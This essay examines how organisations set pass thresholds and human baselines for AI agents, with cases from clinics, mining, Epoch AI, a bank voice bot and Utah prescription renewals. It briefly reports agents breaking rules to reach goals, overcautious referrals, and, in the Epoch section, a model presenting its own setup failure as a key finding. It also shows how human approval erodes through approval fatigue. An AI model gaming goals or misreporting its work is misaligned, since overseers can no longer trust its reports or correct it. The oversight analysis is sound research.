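That verdict is sensible, but the example doesn't show the override changing the result, because the agent would have failed on its average alone. The simple average is only 2.7, and extra weight on reliability and tool use lowers it further.

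The low criticality rating is harder to accept. Broda and Miller list delayed authorisations among the recoverable errors but offer no evidence about how the delays affect patients. A week's delay before a routine scan may only make the patient wait, but a week's delay before a cancer drug could let the disease advance, which resubmitting the form won't undo. Suppose the clinic sends 5,000 requests a year, 2% of them urgent, and the agent mishandles 3% of requests. Three urgent patients a year would then wait for treatment because of the agent, even though the typical error does little harm.

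The clinic could classify each task instead of the whole agent. Reminders and routine bookings could stay under Administrator, while urgent authorisations move to Approver or back to staff. The classification matters most for an agent that is reliable but poor at knowing when to ask for help, because weak escalation judgment is a secondary concern for an Administrator but enough to justify suspending an Approver or restricting its role.

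Broda and Miller write that each role has minimum scores, but they don't give them. Their example also makes the scale unclear, because they count the agent's 3 on task completion as below the minimum although a 3 is supposed to be acceptable. Two clinics could therefore give the same agent identical scores and reach opposite decisions. The scores don't correspond to failure rates. A 3 on reliability might mean one error in 20 tasks or one in 500, so nobody can put it into the harm formula. If a team never wrote down its minimum, nobody can tell later whether the team lowered it.

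### Three modes for a mine dispatch agent

*Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (Guerin, Dehoux and Nakhla, 2026) gives numerical thresholds for EI2ROC, a prototype at a site run by the mining company Eramet. The system is meant for the remote control rooms from which dispatchers direct trucks and shovels in open-pit mines. When a dispatcher asks a question, such as why production fell last week, a language model passes parts of it to specialised agents that analyse the equipment data. The thresholds depend on which of three modes the agent is in.

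| Mode | What the agent may do | Task success | Path correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | Propose an action, which the dispatcher decides on | Better than the unaided dispatcher | Better than the unaided dispatcher |
| Approval | Act once the dispatcher approves | 90% | 85% |
| Automatic | Take certain reversible actions alone | Stricter, no figure | Stricter, no figure |

Task success gives critical tasks more weight. Path correctness measures whether the agent's sequence of tool calls matches a valid way of doing the task. In every mode, the agent must also make no harmful tool calls in scenarios that affect health, safety or the environment, and it must keep a complete record of its decisions.

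Suggestion mode can end up with a stricter threshold than approval mode, because its threshold is relative to the success rate of dispatchers working alone, while approval mode's is fixed. If dispatchers succeed on 94% of tasks, an agent that succeeds on 92% isn't good enough to make suggestions, yet it may act once someone approves. Requiring the agent to meet both thresholds in approval mode would fix this, but would require a measured baseline for dispatchers, which Guerin and colleagues don't yet have.

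Tests that find no harmful calls can't prove that the rate is zero, so software has to block such calls. Guerin and colleagues have specified safety checks to do this, but the prototype doesn't enforce them yet. It relies on its mode settings to send safety-critical and irreversible actions to a dispatcher.

Between 7 April and 30 June 2026, a small number of dispatchers used Guerin and colleagues' prototype on 31 days. Running the models cost $19.63 in total, which implies between 40 and 70 queries. The paper details four of them, all requests for analysis, which took between 70 and 130 seconds and cost between 28 and 42 cents each. Guerin and colleagues had no baseline, reference answers or human grading, and they say plainly that this was not an evaluation. They are still writing the test scenarios and have not built the software to run them, so nobody has yet tested the agent against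 any of these thresholds.

### Checking the appeal to IEC 61508

Guerin and colleagues defend their approval-mode figures partly by citing IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems. The standard covers safety functions, such as a sensor and controller that close a valve when pressure gets dangerously high. Engineers assign each function one of four safety integrity levels, depending on how much it must reduce risk (Lundteigen, 2026, *Functional Safety*).

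| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per demand, if needed less than once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

A "demand" is an occasion when the function has to work. In Lundteigen's example, a level 2 function fails on one demand in 200. If a demand arises once a year, the function fails to stop the hazard about once in 200 years.

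Guerin and colleagues call their figures consistent with level 2 because that level requires the vast majority of decisions to be correct. But an agent with a 90% success rate fails 10% of the time, and level 2 allows dangerous failures on only 0.1% to 1% of demands. The agent therefore fits level 2 only if at most a tenth of its failures are dangerous. That could well be true of an agent that mostly answers questions about productivity, where a typical failure might be a miscalculated average, but nobody has measured it. If every failure were dangerous, the agent would not meet even level 1, which requires a dangerous failure rate below 10%.

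Dispatchers could catch some of the agent's dangerous errors before approving its recommendations. If half of the agent's failures are dangerous, 5% of its recommendations are dangerously wrong, and dispatchers would have to catch at least 80% of those to bring the rate down to 1%. If all its failures are dangerous, dispatchers would have to catch at least 90%.

A more basic problem with the comparison is that the per-demand limits apply to functions needed less than once a year, whereas dispatchers would use this agent every day. If it made one recommendation an hour and 1% were dangerously wrong, it would average one dangerous failure per 100 hours, which is 10,000 times the level 2 hourly limit of one per million hours. Even at the prototype's light use, a 1% rate would be about 200 times that limit.

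It may be fairer to treat the agent as part of the mine's ordinary control system, with separate safety functions, such as emergency stops, to protect people. But then the integrity levels apply to those functions and can't justify a pass mark for the agent. Besides a failure rate, a level also determines how strictly engineers must design, program and maintain the function. Lundteigen adds that the current edition of the standard, from 2010, does not permit AI in safety functions. One reason she gives is that training data only vaguely specifies what the system should do. Another is that engineers can't review its code as they would ordinary code. Work on a standard for AI in safety functions is under way.

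The standard doesn't support the 90% figure, though 90% could still be a reasonable starting point. Guerin and colleagues call their figures "working values" for a panel of dispatchers and supervisors to revise.

### Whether human approval justifies a lower threshold

Guerin and colleagues also argue that if path correctness falls below about 85%, a dispatcher has to reconstruct the agent's reasoning from scratch to confirm that an action is safe, so approval no longer saves time. This is plausible, but the source they cite is their own earlier paper on forecasting the capacity of truck fleets, which seems an unlikely place to find evidence about how people review an agent's work.

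People can also trust an agent too much when its process looks sound. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. In one task, the agent compared the prices of annual passes and day tickets at an aquarium. In six of the twelve completed attempts, it couldn't find the youth price and estimated one, and only three of those six participants noticed.

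In a second experiment in the same work, twelve employees of a large technology firm judged whether an agent's finished answers were correct. They spotted 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so the ranking is uncertain. If dispatchers caught errors at these rates and an agent failed 10% of the time, they would miss errors in 3.5% to 6.1% of its recommendations. To keep dangerous errors within 1% of recommendations, no more than about 16% to 29% of the missed errors could be dangerous.

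Dispatchers know their mine far better than these participants knew the websites, so they might do better, at least until the hundredth approval of a shift, when they might do worse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, in responses to a US government consultation, identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. People get used to confirmation requests and start to approve them without looking.

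Some users stop reviewing an agent's actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and human review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the approval request didn't show what the action would do. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they can't show how often review fails overall. But they do show that an agent that is supposed to wait for approval can end up acting without it.

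Asking people for approval less often should leave them more attention for each request, provided that the system picks the right actions to refer. Microsoft has argued that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to people. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks.

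Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing an agent gradually erodes the skills that oversight needs, since people who seldom do the work themselves become worse at judging it. They suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, and for reviewers who disagree with the agent less and less. Both signs are ambiguous because they could also appear if the agent has improved. Planting errors for reviewers to catch avoids that ambiguity, and when a reviewer misses one, Mitchell and colleagues would give them a break, a different task or retraining.

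In the mine, planted errors would have to resemble the dangerous ones, and the software would have to block any that a dispatcher approved. If dispatchers caught 30 out of 30, the rule of three would put their miss rate below about 10%. That would be enough to reduce a 10% failure rate to 1%, even if every failure were dangerous. The result would hold only for similar errors and workloads. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may reuse the data to judge staff. They recommend that reviewers not benefit from approving the agent's output. A dispatcher whose bonus depends on tonnage might not meet that condition.

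So human approval can justify a lower threshold, but only by as much as the reviewers' measured catch rate supports. Many organisations depend on this rate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 deployed agent systems, which found that 74% rely mainly on human evaluation. An organisation could keep full review until it has measured the agent's failures and the reviewers' catch rate, then remove review in stages, as Utah plans to do for prescription renewals.

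### Deciding which roles to automate

Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, start one step earlier, with whether an organisation should hand a role to AI at all. They work at the AI lab of the bank Santander, though their protocol is not the bank's policy. A role has to pass five gates in order. The first requires a net benefit of at least 15%, normally measured as savings per case. The other four score a risk from 0 to 1:

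- Lost know-how: the organisation loses judgment that nobody has written down.
- Lost resilience: no person can step in when automated systems fail together.
- Regulatory exposure: the law requires human oversight, or may come to require it.
- Lost trust: customers or staff expect to deal with a person.

A role that scores 0.70 or more at a gate stops there. Depending on the gate, people keep the role, AI does the work under supervision, or AI assists a person who decides. The thresholds are the same for every role, but each role has its own scores and its own margin, the distance between the deciding score and the threshold.

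| Role | Deciding score | Threshold | Outcome | Rise in threshold before the outcome changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice entry | Combined risk, 0.10 | 0.60 | Automate | No limit |
| First response to software incidents | Lost resilience, 0.82 | 0.70 | People keep the role | 17.1% |
| Coaching of managers | Lost trust, 0.83 | 0.70 | AI assists, a person decides | 18.6% |
| Senior review of system designs | Lost know-how, 0.80 | 0.70 | People keep the role | 14.3% |

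The combined risk is a weighted average of the four risk scores, with a stricter threshold of 0.60. A role that scores 0.65 on every risk passes each gate but fails this last check, and AI may then do the work only under supervision. An organisation testing agents could use both this check and Broda and Miller's minimums, because the minimums catch a bad score hidden by a good average and this check catches several mediocre scores that each just pass.

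Stating the margins is good practice because it shows which decisions are close. But the margins cover only changes to the threshold, and the scores also depend on judgment. For example, the senior design review exceeds its threshold by 0.10. A second assessor might rate the need for expert judgment one step lower on the five-point scale, rate the documentation one step better, and call the impact of errors "high" instead of "critical". Under the published formula, the score for lost know-how would then fall by about 0.12, to 0.68, and the role would pass that gate. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how closely assessors agree.

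They also set the thresholds partly by looking at these same four examples, so the examples' wide margins are unsurprising. The weights and thresholds are based on expert consensus within the lab. A comparison with the outcomes of past automation decisions is under way but has no results yet.

The protocol also includes a warning for whole processes, which applies when automated tasks take up at least 80% of the working time, unless regulation requires a person at some step. In a loan process with five equal tasks, automating all five triggers the warning. If the law requires a person to supervise the underwriting, the automated share is exactly 80%, and the legal requirement cancels the warning. Broda and Miller also class underwriting as low criticality. But the legal requirement would cancel the warning even if the supervisor approved every loan without reading it, so a measured catch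 rate would be a better condition.

Every change to a threshold or weight gets a version number, a timestamp and an approver's signature. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues argue that this prevents anyone from disguising a search for the desired outcome as routine tuning. But the record shows only who made the change and when, not whether that person had already seen the score. A manager who wanted to automate the senior design review could sign for a new threshold of 0.81, and the record would look in order. The manager could also get the review through the same gate without changing the threshold, by reassessing the role and changing three answers by one step each.

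## Measuring a local baseline in health care and other organisations

The developers of the mine dispatch agent set thresholds before anyone had measured how well dispatchers do the job. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems, AI developers and researchers, instead endorses almost no thresholds and tells each organisation to set its own from a local baseline.

CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* lists metrics for health-care agents, such as voice agents that book appointments, along with figures from published research. CHAI calls these figures "reference points" rather than universal pass marks, because performance varies with the care setting, specialty, workflow and patients. It also wants organisations to revisit their thresholds when they use an agent more heavily or its case mix changes. When it released the framework in July, CHAI (2026) acknowledged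 that there is no accepted gold standard for evaluating agents.

### Safety metrics without supported thresholds

The framework contains 36 safety and reliability metrics, and no cited study supports a general pass mark for any of them. In many entries, a specific threshold appears only with a warning that the evidence doesn't support it.

| Metric | What the cited research found | Threshold that lacks support |
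|---|---|---|
| Breaking rules to reach a goal | 0% to 62.8% across 12 language models, and at least 25% for most | At most 10% |
| Safety score on 2,000 test cases | None of 16 agents scored above 60% | 60% |
| Correct steps when using tools | Human labellers agreed with one another on 89.1% of steps | At least 80% |
| Forbidden content in replies | Two older models revealed private information in 39% and 57% of test cases | 0% |
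| Reliability of the voice platform | 76 of 80,381 patient-safety reports involved computer downtime | 99.9% uptime |
| Escalation to staff | No escalation rate for health-care scheduling | None named |
| Failing to flag or do something necessary | No figure | None named |

The unsupported numbers probably came from organisations that were already using them. According to CHAI's *Methodology for T&E Framework Development*, members submitted metrics from their own work alongside those from a literature review, and could attach benchmarks. One entry outside the safety group mentions limits of 5% and 8% on callers who hang up early, but it cites a study of online health services between 1999 and 2002 that didn't measure hang-ups.

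CHAI is right to reject 60%, the best result so far, as a target for the safety score, because the amount of harm considered acceptable would then depend on what current technology can achieve. Readers could mistake its caution about the 0% limit on forbidden content for a reason not to set one. No study has validated that limit, but an absolute cap doesn't need a study to justify it. A hospital can decide, for example, that an agent must never disclose one patient's records to another.

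None of the 36 entries gives a figure for how well staff do on the same measure, so a hospital has to collect that figure itself. The research offers little other evidence. CHAI notes that many studies used simulations or early prototypes, and that data on real outcomes are scarce.

Teams also need to define failure carefully before they compare staff with an agent. CHAI divides escalations into those that policy requires, those that reflect sensible caution, and rescues, where the agent failed at something it should have managed, and it counts only rescues as failures. Suppose a scheduling agent passes 12% of calls to staff, made up of 7% required, 3% cautious and 2% rescues. Its failure rate is 2%, and a team that tried to reduce the 12% could suppress the handovers that protect patients. CHAI therefore wants agents to escalate every clinical red flag, and teams to exempt these escalations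 from optimisation. The escalation rate also doesn't count calls that the agent kept but should have handed over. Only a review of the calls it kept would find these.

### How a baseline changes the meaning of a score

Paul, Jani and colleagues (2025), whose results CHAI reports, compared 150 emergency cases in which AI assisted with triage (deciding how urgently each patient needs care) with 150 cases of ordinary triage. The AI-assisted decisions were right in 89.3% of cases (16 errors), compared with 74.7% (38 errors) for ordinary triage. AI-assisted triage was more accurate than this baseline even though it fell below the 90% safety mark that Microsoft suggests for a low-risk internal tool.

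If a hospital's nurses already prioritise 95% of patients correctly, a tool that achieved 89.3% would more than double the errors. The 89.3% figure also describes AI-assisted triage, so it can't justify letting an agent do triage alone.

Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), also in CHAI's framework, had resident physicians revise draft summaries of patients' hospital stays until the drafts met a set standard. The residents changed 31.5% of the text in drafts by a language model, compared with 44.8% in drafts by physicians.

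This comparison supports a claim about editing effort, but it is only weak evidence about safety. Correcting a wrong drug dose in a 500-word summary may change one word, or 0.2% of the text. Residents may also edit less because they noticed fewer errors. CHAI's *Agentic AI*, which sets the framework's scope, excludes static prediction models and one-shot summarising without tools, so both examples may fall outside that scope.

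A human baseline can also show that a pass mark is unrealistic. WebArena tests everyday web tasks such as shopping and posting in forums. People completed 78.24% of the tasks, according to CHAI, so they too would have missed a pass mark of 85%.

### Measuring the baseline step by step

A clinic that wants to compare an agent with the staff who ask insurers to authorise treatment first has to decide what counts as an error. CHAI recommends asking clinicians how they would supervise a member of staff doing the task, and then what the agent could get wrong that a person almost certainly wouldn't. For example, an agent might silently carry on when it should have stopped and escalated. If staff never make that mistake, their record is a poor guide to how often an agent should be allowed to make it, and the clinic needs an absolute cap.

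The clinic then draws a random sample of past requests, hides the original decisions, and gives the requests to both staff and the agent. Both need the same patient records, insurers' rules and time limit. The staff should be a fair sample of those who normally do the work, not the two best or the two newest.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. Under it, developers should report how many people took part in a human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and any differences between the human and AI tests. Reports often omit such details. In the *HumanVQA* (2026) audit of 101 benchmark reports for AI models that interpret images, 49 had a human baseline, and only one stated a time limit for the participants.

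Staff who know they are being tested may work more carefully than usual. The clinic can avoid this by grading work they have already done. It then has to give the agent the records as they stood when the staff did the work, without later corrections, or the agent will have an unfair advantage.

If staff and the agent can't handle the same requests, the clinic has to correct for case mix. In this invented example, the agent has mostly handled routine requests.

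| | Agent's own requests | Staff's requests | Agent, if it had the staff's mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 18 errors in 900 (2%) | 5 errors in 500 (1%) | 10 errors in 500 |
| Complex | 12 errors in 100 (12%) | 35 errors in 500 (7%) | 60 errors in 500 |
| Total | 30 errors in 1,000 (3%) | 40 errors in 1,000 (4%) | 70 errors in 1,000 (7%) |

The agent appears to outperform staff, with an error rate of 3% against their 4%, but it does worse than they do on both kinds of request. If it handled the same mix of requests as staff, its error rate would be 7%. This correction works only if "complex" means the same thing for the agent's requests as for the staff's. The agent's 12% error rate on complex requests also comes from just 100 requests, so the clinic should treat the 7% as a rough estimate.

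The same graders should then mark both sets of work without knowing who did it. If the agent's graders are stricter than the staff's, part of the difference in scores will come from the graders. *Deep Research for Recommender Systems* (2026) describes a suitable procedure, though only for comparing AI systems. Evaluators scored anonymous reports in random order on six dimensions, using specific descriptions of behaviour instead of overall impressions. Hiding the source is harder when comparing an agent with a person, because graders may recognise the agent's style. The clinic could put every request into the same template before grading.

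A language model is a risky grader here. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested models on Epoch AI's own work and found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. A clinic that uses a model to save time should at least compare its grades with the grades people gave the same sample.

The clinic also needs enough cases to estimate error rates precisely, and it should report a confidence interval for both the staff and the agent. Four errors in 100 requests and 40 errors in 1,000 both give a rate of 4%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6% to 9.8% for the smaller sample and from about 3% to 5.4% for the larger one. With the smaller sample, the staff's true rate could be 2% or 9%, so a threshold of "no worse than staff" would be too imprecise to be of much use.

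Showing that an agent is no worse than staff takes more cases still. Suppose staff err on 4% of requests, the agent is equally good, and the clinic accepts a margin of two percentage points above the staff error rate. The clinic needs about 1,200 graded requests each from staff and the agent for an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the agent is within the margin. With a margin of one point, it needs about 4,700 from each, which is nearly a year's work for a clinic that sends 5,000 requests a year. It needs fewer if staff and the agent handle the same requests and tend to fail on the same ones.

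In the triage comparison, the gap was 14.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 23 points. So 150 cases in each group were enough to detect a difference, but not to tell whether the improvement was modest or very large.

Finally, the clinic should weight errors by severity. Suppose eight of the 16 errors in AI-assisted triage left a seriously ill patient waiting, compared with five of the 38 in ordinary triage, and the remaining errors only moved forward someone who could have waited. If the first kind of error is ten times as bad, AI-assisted triage has a weighted total of 88 and ordinary triage 83. AI-assisted triage would then do slightly more harm, despite making fewer than half as many errors. The hospital has to choose the factor of ten before it sees the results, because a factor of five would reverse the ranking.

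### Keeping the baseline usable

A baseline goes out of date when the work changes. If the clinic opens a cancer unit and its share of urgent requests rises from 2% to 10%, it needs to measure both the staff and the agent again.

Once the agent takes over routine requests, the clinic can no longer measure how well staff would have handled them. It could keep sending a random 5% of requests to staff. At 5,000 requests a year, that would be 250, enough to detect a large change in the staff's error rate but not a small one. Those staff may also be out of practice, which is another reason to keep the original baseline.

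All this assumes that someone reviews the agent. One health system told CHAI's working group that staff had used approved low-code tools to build about three times as many agents as there were use cases that had passed formal review.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has compared AI models with the standard it expects of its employees. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data-centre research and the design of experiments. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that each model received about as much context as a new employee would and had its own workspace and Google account. Each model attempted every task once, without help.

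Graders checked the work against a rubric of requirements, where a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. They don't take this to mean that the models are 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements. If an employee had submitted any of this work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back.

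An average can mislead. For example, in a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A grader could credit such a report for its structure, charts and writing even though its main conclusion was wrong.

In November, Epoch tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong found that none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In October, GPT-6 Astra had scored 169 on the index and Fable 5.1 had scored 166, but the two performed about equally on Epoch's tasks.

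An organisation choosing between the November models by index score would have had no reason to prefer either, and could have picked the one that did much worse on the organisation's own work. But a small test can exaggerate such gaps. With 11 tasks, a 17-point difference can come from just two tasks that one model gets almost entirely right and the other almost entirely wrong.

Epoch's rubric sets out what finished work should contain, which makes it a standard rather than a baseline. Employees' first drafts may not meet every requirement either, and employees can ask questions and revise. To get a baseline, Epoch would have to give employees the same tasks under the same conditions and grade their work with the same rubric. If employees averaged 80%, for example, a model's 65% would look better than it does against a perfect score, though Epoch might still refuse to publish work of either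 quality.

The choice of tasks also affects the score. Epoch removed a basic chart task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If the task had stayed in the October test with a score of 100%, and every task counted equally, the model's average would have been about 68%. Dropping solved tasks makes sense for tracking what remains hard, but an organisation that wants to know how an agent would perform on its whole workload has to include them in proportion to how often they occur.

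These scores measure the quality of the models' work, not its safety. A cluttered chart wastes a reader's time but harms nobody, while a model could produce an excellent report after opening files it had no permission to read. Because the models had working accounts, an organisation running a similar test could also log every message sent, file changed and permission used, and count violations separately.

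### The Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia may have relied on a badly measured baseline in 2025. In July it announced 90 job cuts, 45 of them in customer service because of a new voice bot on its enquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked* reports that the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

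The Finance Sector Union disputed this. Its members said that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed the 45 cuts and apologised.

The bank and the union explained the error differently. In Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*, a bank spokesperson said that the bank's assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The statement doesn't mention call volumes. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says that management admitted it hadn't properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, citing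 the Australian Financial Review, reports that the bank conceded that calls had risen but still insisted that the bot had cut them by 2,000 a week.

Both claims about calls could be true. Suppose staff answered 50,000 calls a week before the bank introduced the bot. If the bot takes over 2,000 and demand grows by 5,000, staff now answer 53,000. Without the bot they would answer 55,000, so it has helped, but the bank still needs more staff than before. Comparing the number of calls staff answer with the previous month's figure can't separate the bot's effect from the growth in demand.

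Even if the figure of 2,000 calls a week is right, it seems too small to justify the cuts. Divided among 45 full-time jobs, it comes to about 44 calls per person, and each call would have to take about 50 minutes to fill a working week. The bank may have counted other savings, but the bot was meant for simple requests, which are usually short.

A better test would have sent a random share of callers straight to staff and the rest to the bot, then compared how much staff time each group needed, including repeat calls. Random assignment would have kept the rise in demand from distorting the comparison. The bank's call data are not public, and the union complained that the bank repeatedly refused to be open about them, so a badly measured baseline is a likely but unproven explanation. The dispute was about workload, so it provides no evidence on how often the bot gave customers wrong or harmful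 answers.

### When the baseline itself is wrong

As with refunds, a low staff baseline makes a weak agent look acceptable. Where ordinary triage is right 74.7% of the time, a "no worse than staff" threshold lets the agent get about one priority in four wrong. The choice of baseline can also change the result. Hong found that in Epoch's November test no model met the employee standard, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, so the same work would pass if compared with the contractor's and fail by the employee standard.

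Comparing an agent with contractors is reasonable if contractors do the job now. But a manager who wants to launch an agent could make it look safer by comparing it with the night shift, the newest recruits or an outsourced team with a poor record. The organisation should therefore choose the comparison group before testing.

Some published baselines err in the other direction. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, and human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work. Freelancers had already completed these projects, so the human baseline can't include any that a freelancer abandoned. The index also leans towards multimedia work because judges must be able to assess the results visually, according to Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?*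 A company that wants an agent to process invoices would learn little from it.

Unrecorded human errors make an agent look worse than it is. Suppose the clinic's incident log lists 20 errors in 5,000 authorisation requests, a rate of 0.4%, while blind grading shows that staff err on 4%. An agent that errs on 3% of comparable requests has more than seven times the logged error rate, but makes a quarter fewer errors than the staff. This problem is common because software can log everything an agent does, while organisations often record staff errors only when someone complains. Omissions are especially easy to miss, since a referral that nobody sent may leave no trace. Crash statistics have the same gap, because drivers don't report every minor collision.

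Where no answer key exists, an agent can be scored on how often it agrees with staff, as Utah does by comparing an agent with physicians on prescription renewals. This method marks the agent correct when it repeats a physician's mistake and wrong when it avoids one. Independent graders who review the disagreements can identify the cases where the agent was right. To find shared mistakes, they also have to review a sample of the cases where the agent and the physician agreed.

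## Prescription renewals by an AI agent in Utah

Utah allows an AI agent to renew prescriptions, and the state plans to phase out physician review of the agent's decisions. The agent belongs to Doctronic, a company that offers an AI health assistant and video visits with doctors. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) sets out the terms. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. The state's licensing division agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against Doctronic for these renewals for a period of 12 months. The service opened to patients in January 2026.

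The agent may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. It may not start a new drug or change a dose. The agreement lists 192 eligible drugs and supplements, from allergy tablets to blood thinners. The list excludes controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics.

A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The agent checks the prescription in Surescripts, a national database of pharmacy records, and asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in health. It then recommends the renewal or passes the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

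| Phase | Cases in the signed agreement | Physician review | Measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Share of requests approved, agreement with physicians, successful transmission |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards | How often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Patient satisfaction, time to renewal |

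### What the 250 counts

News reports disagree about what the threshold of 250 refers to. Drug Topics (2026) counts requests, while Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) and Fortune (2026) count renewals in each class of drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains the discrepancy. The agent was originally due to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but under an amended rule, each medication group advances separately once the agent has handled 250 prescriptions in that group. In January, Axios described the per-class count as Doctronic's own requirement, so the company may have adopted it before the state did.

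The amendment makes the first phase much longer. The drug list has nine classes, and if each class is a group, physicians will review 2,250 renewals before the last group advances. But counting prescriptions instead of patients weakens the evidence a little. Doctronic's co-chief executive Matt Pavelle says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that many people return almost immediately for a second or third prescription. Renewals for the same patient share one medical history, so they aren't fully independent tests.

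### Who decides when review ends

Doctronic's agreement lists measures but sets no passing score for any of them. The Office writes that clinical pilots ordinarily have to meet a numerical rate of agreement with physicians, and that they don't advance if they miss a benchmark. Without that number in the agreement, an outsider can't tell whether the agent has met it.

The Office must approve the move to phase two. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) makes "consistent safety" the condition for that move but does not define it. The Office's director can amend the safety protocol in writing after consulting the licensing division, and the Office can end the agreement at any time for any reason. The state's medical board has only an advisory role.

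When a physician disagrees with the agent, a further review scores the risk using what officials call an established academic procedure, which they don't name. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months after launch, reports that Doctronic supplied the analyses. The cases ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Those ratings could support a proper threshold, such as no disagreement above minor risk in 250 renewals, if someone independent of the company assigned them.

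The approval rate is a poor measure of safety because it rises when the agent becomes less cautious. Doctronic's other co-chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests after physicians found some of its referrals too cautious. If it does, the renewals physicians have already reviewed will be evidence of how the agent performed under the old settings.

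### The first five months

The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small and doesn't give its size, so the percentages are easier to follow for an imaginary 1,000 requests:

- The agent recommends renewal for 720 (72%) and passes 280 to a physician.
- The first reviewer agrees with 655 of the 720 recommendations (91%) and wants more information on the other 65.
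- A second physician looks at those 65 and finds about 43 of the renewals appropriate. That raises the published figure to 97%, and leaves about 22 that neither physician would approve without more information.
- Of the 280 cases passed on, physicians consider 193 referrals appropriate (69%) and 87 overly cautious.

Reviewers wanted information such as lab results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The Office welcomed the excess caution and said it was in no hurry to reduce it.

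The 97% figure makes the agent look better than the 91% figure does, because a second physician's opinion could only raise the score. There is no report that the 655 renewals that the first physician had approved were sent to a second. If the second physician had wanted more information on 5% of them, both physicians would have approved about 86% of all the renewals.

The missing sample size also matters. If the results came from 250 requests, the agent recommended about 180 renewals, and the 95% confidence interval around the 91% is roughly 86% to 94%. The remaining 3% could still affect many people. At 20,000 requests a year, the agent would recommend 14,400 renewals, about 430 of which would lack information that two physicians wanted. Most of those might do no harm, but in phase three most would go out without anyone checking them.

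### Why the company's earlier figure was higher

When it applied to the state, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care video visits in which its AI's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Pavelle and Oskowitz were among the study's authors. The 99.2% and 91% figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't mean the agent got worse.

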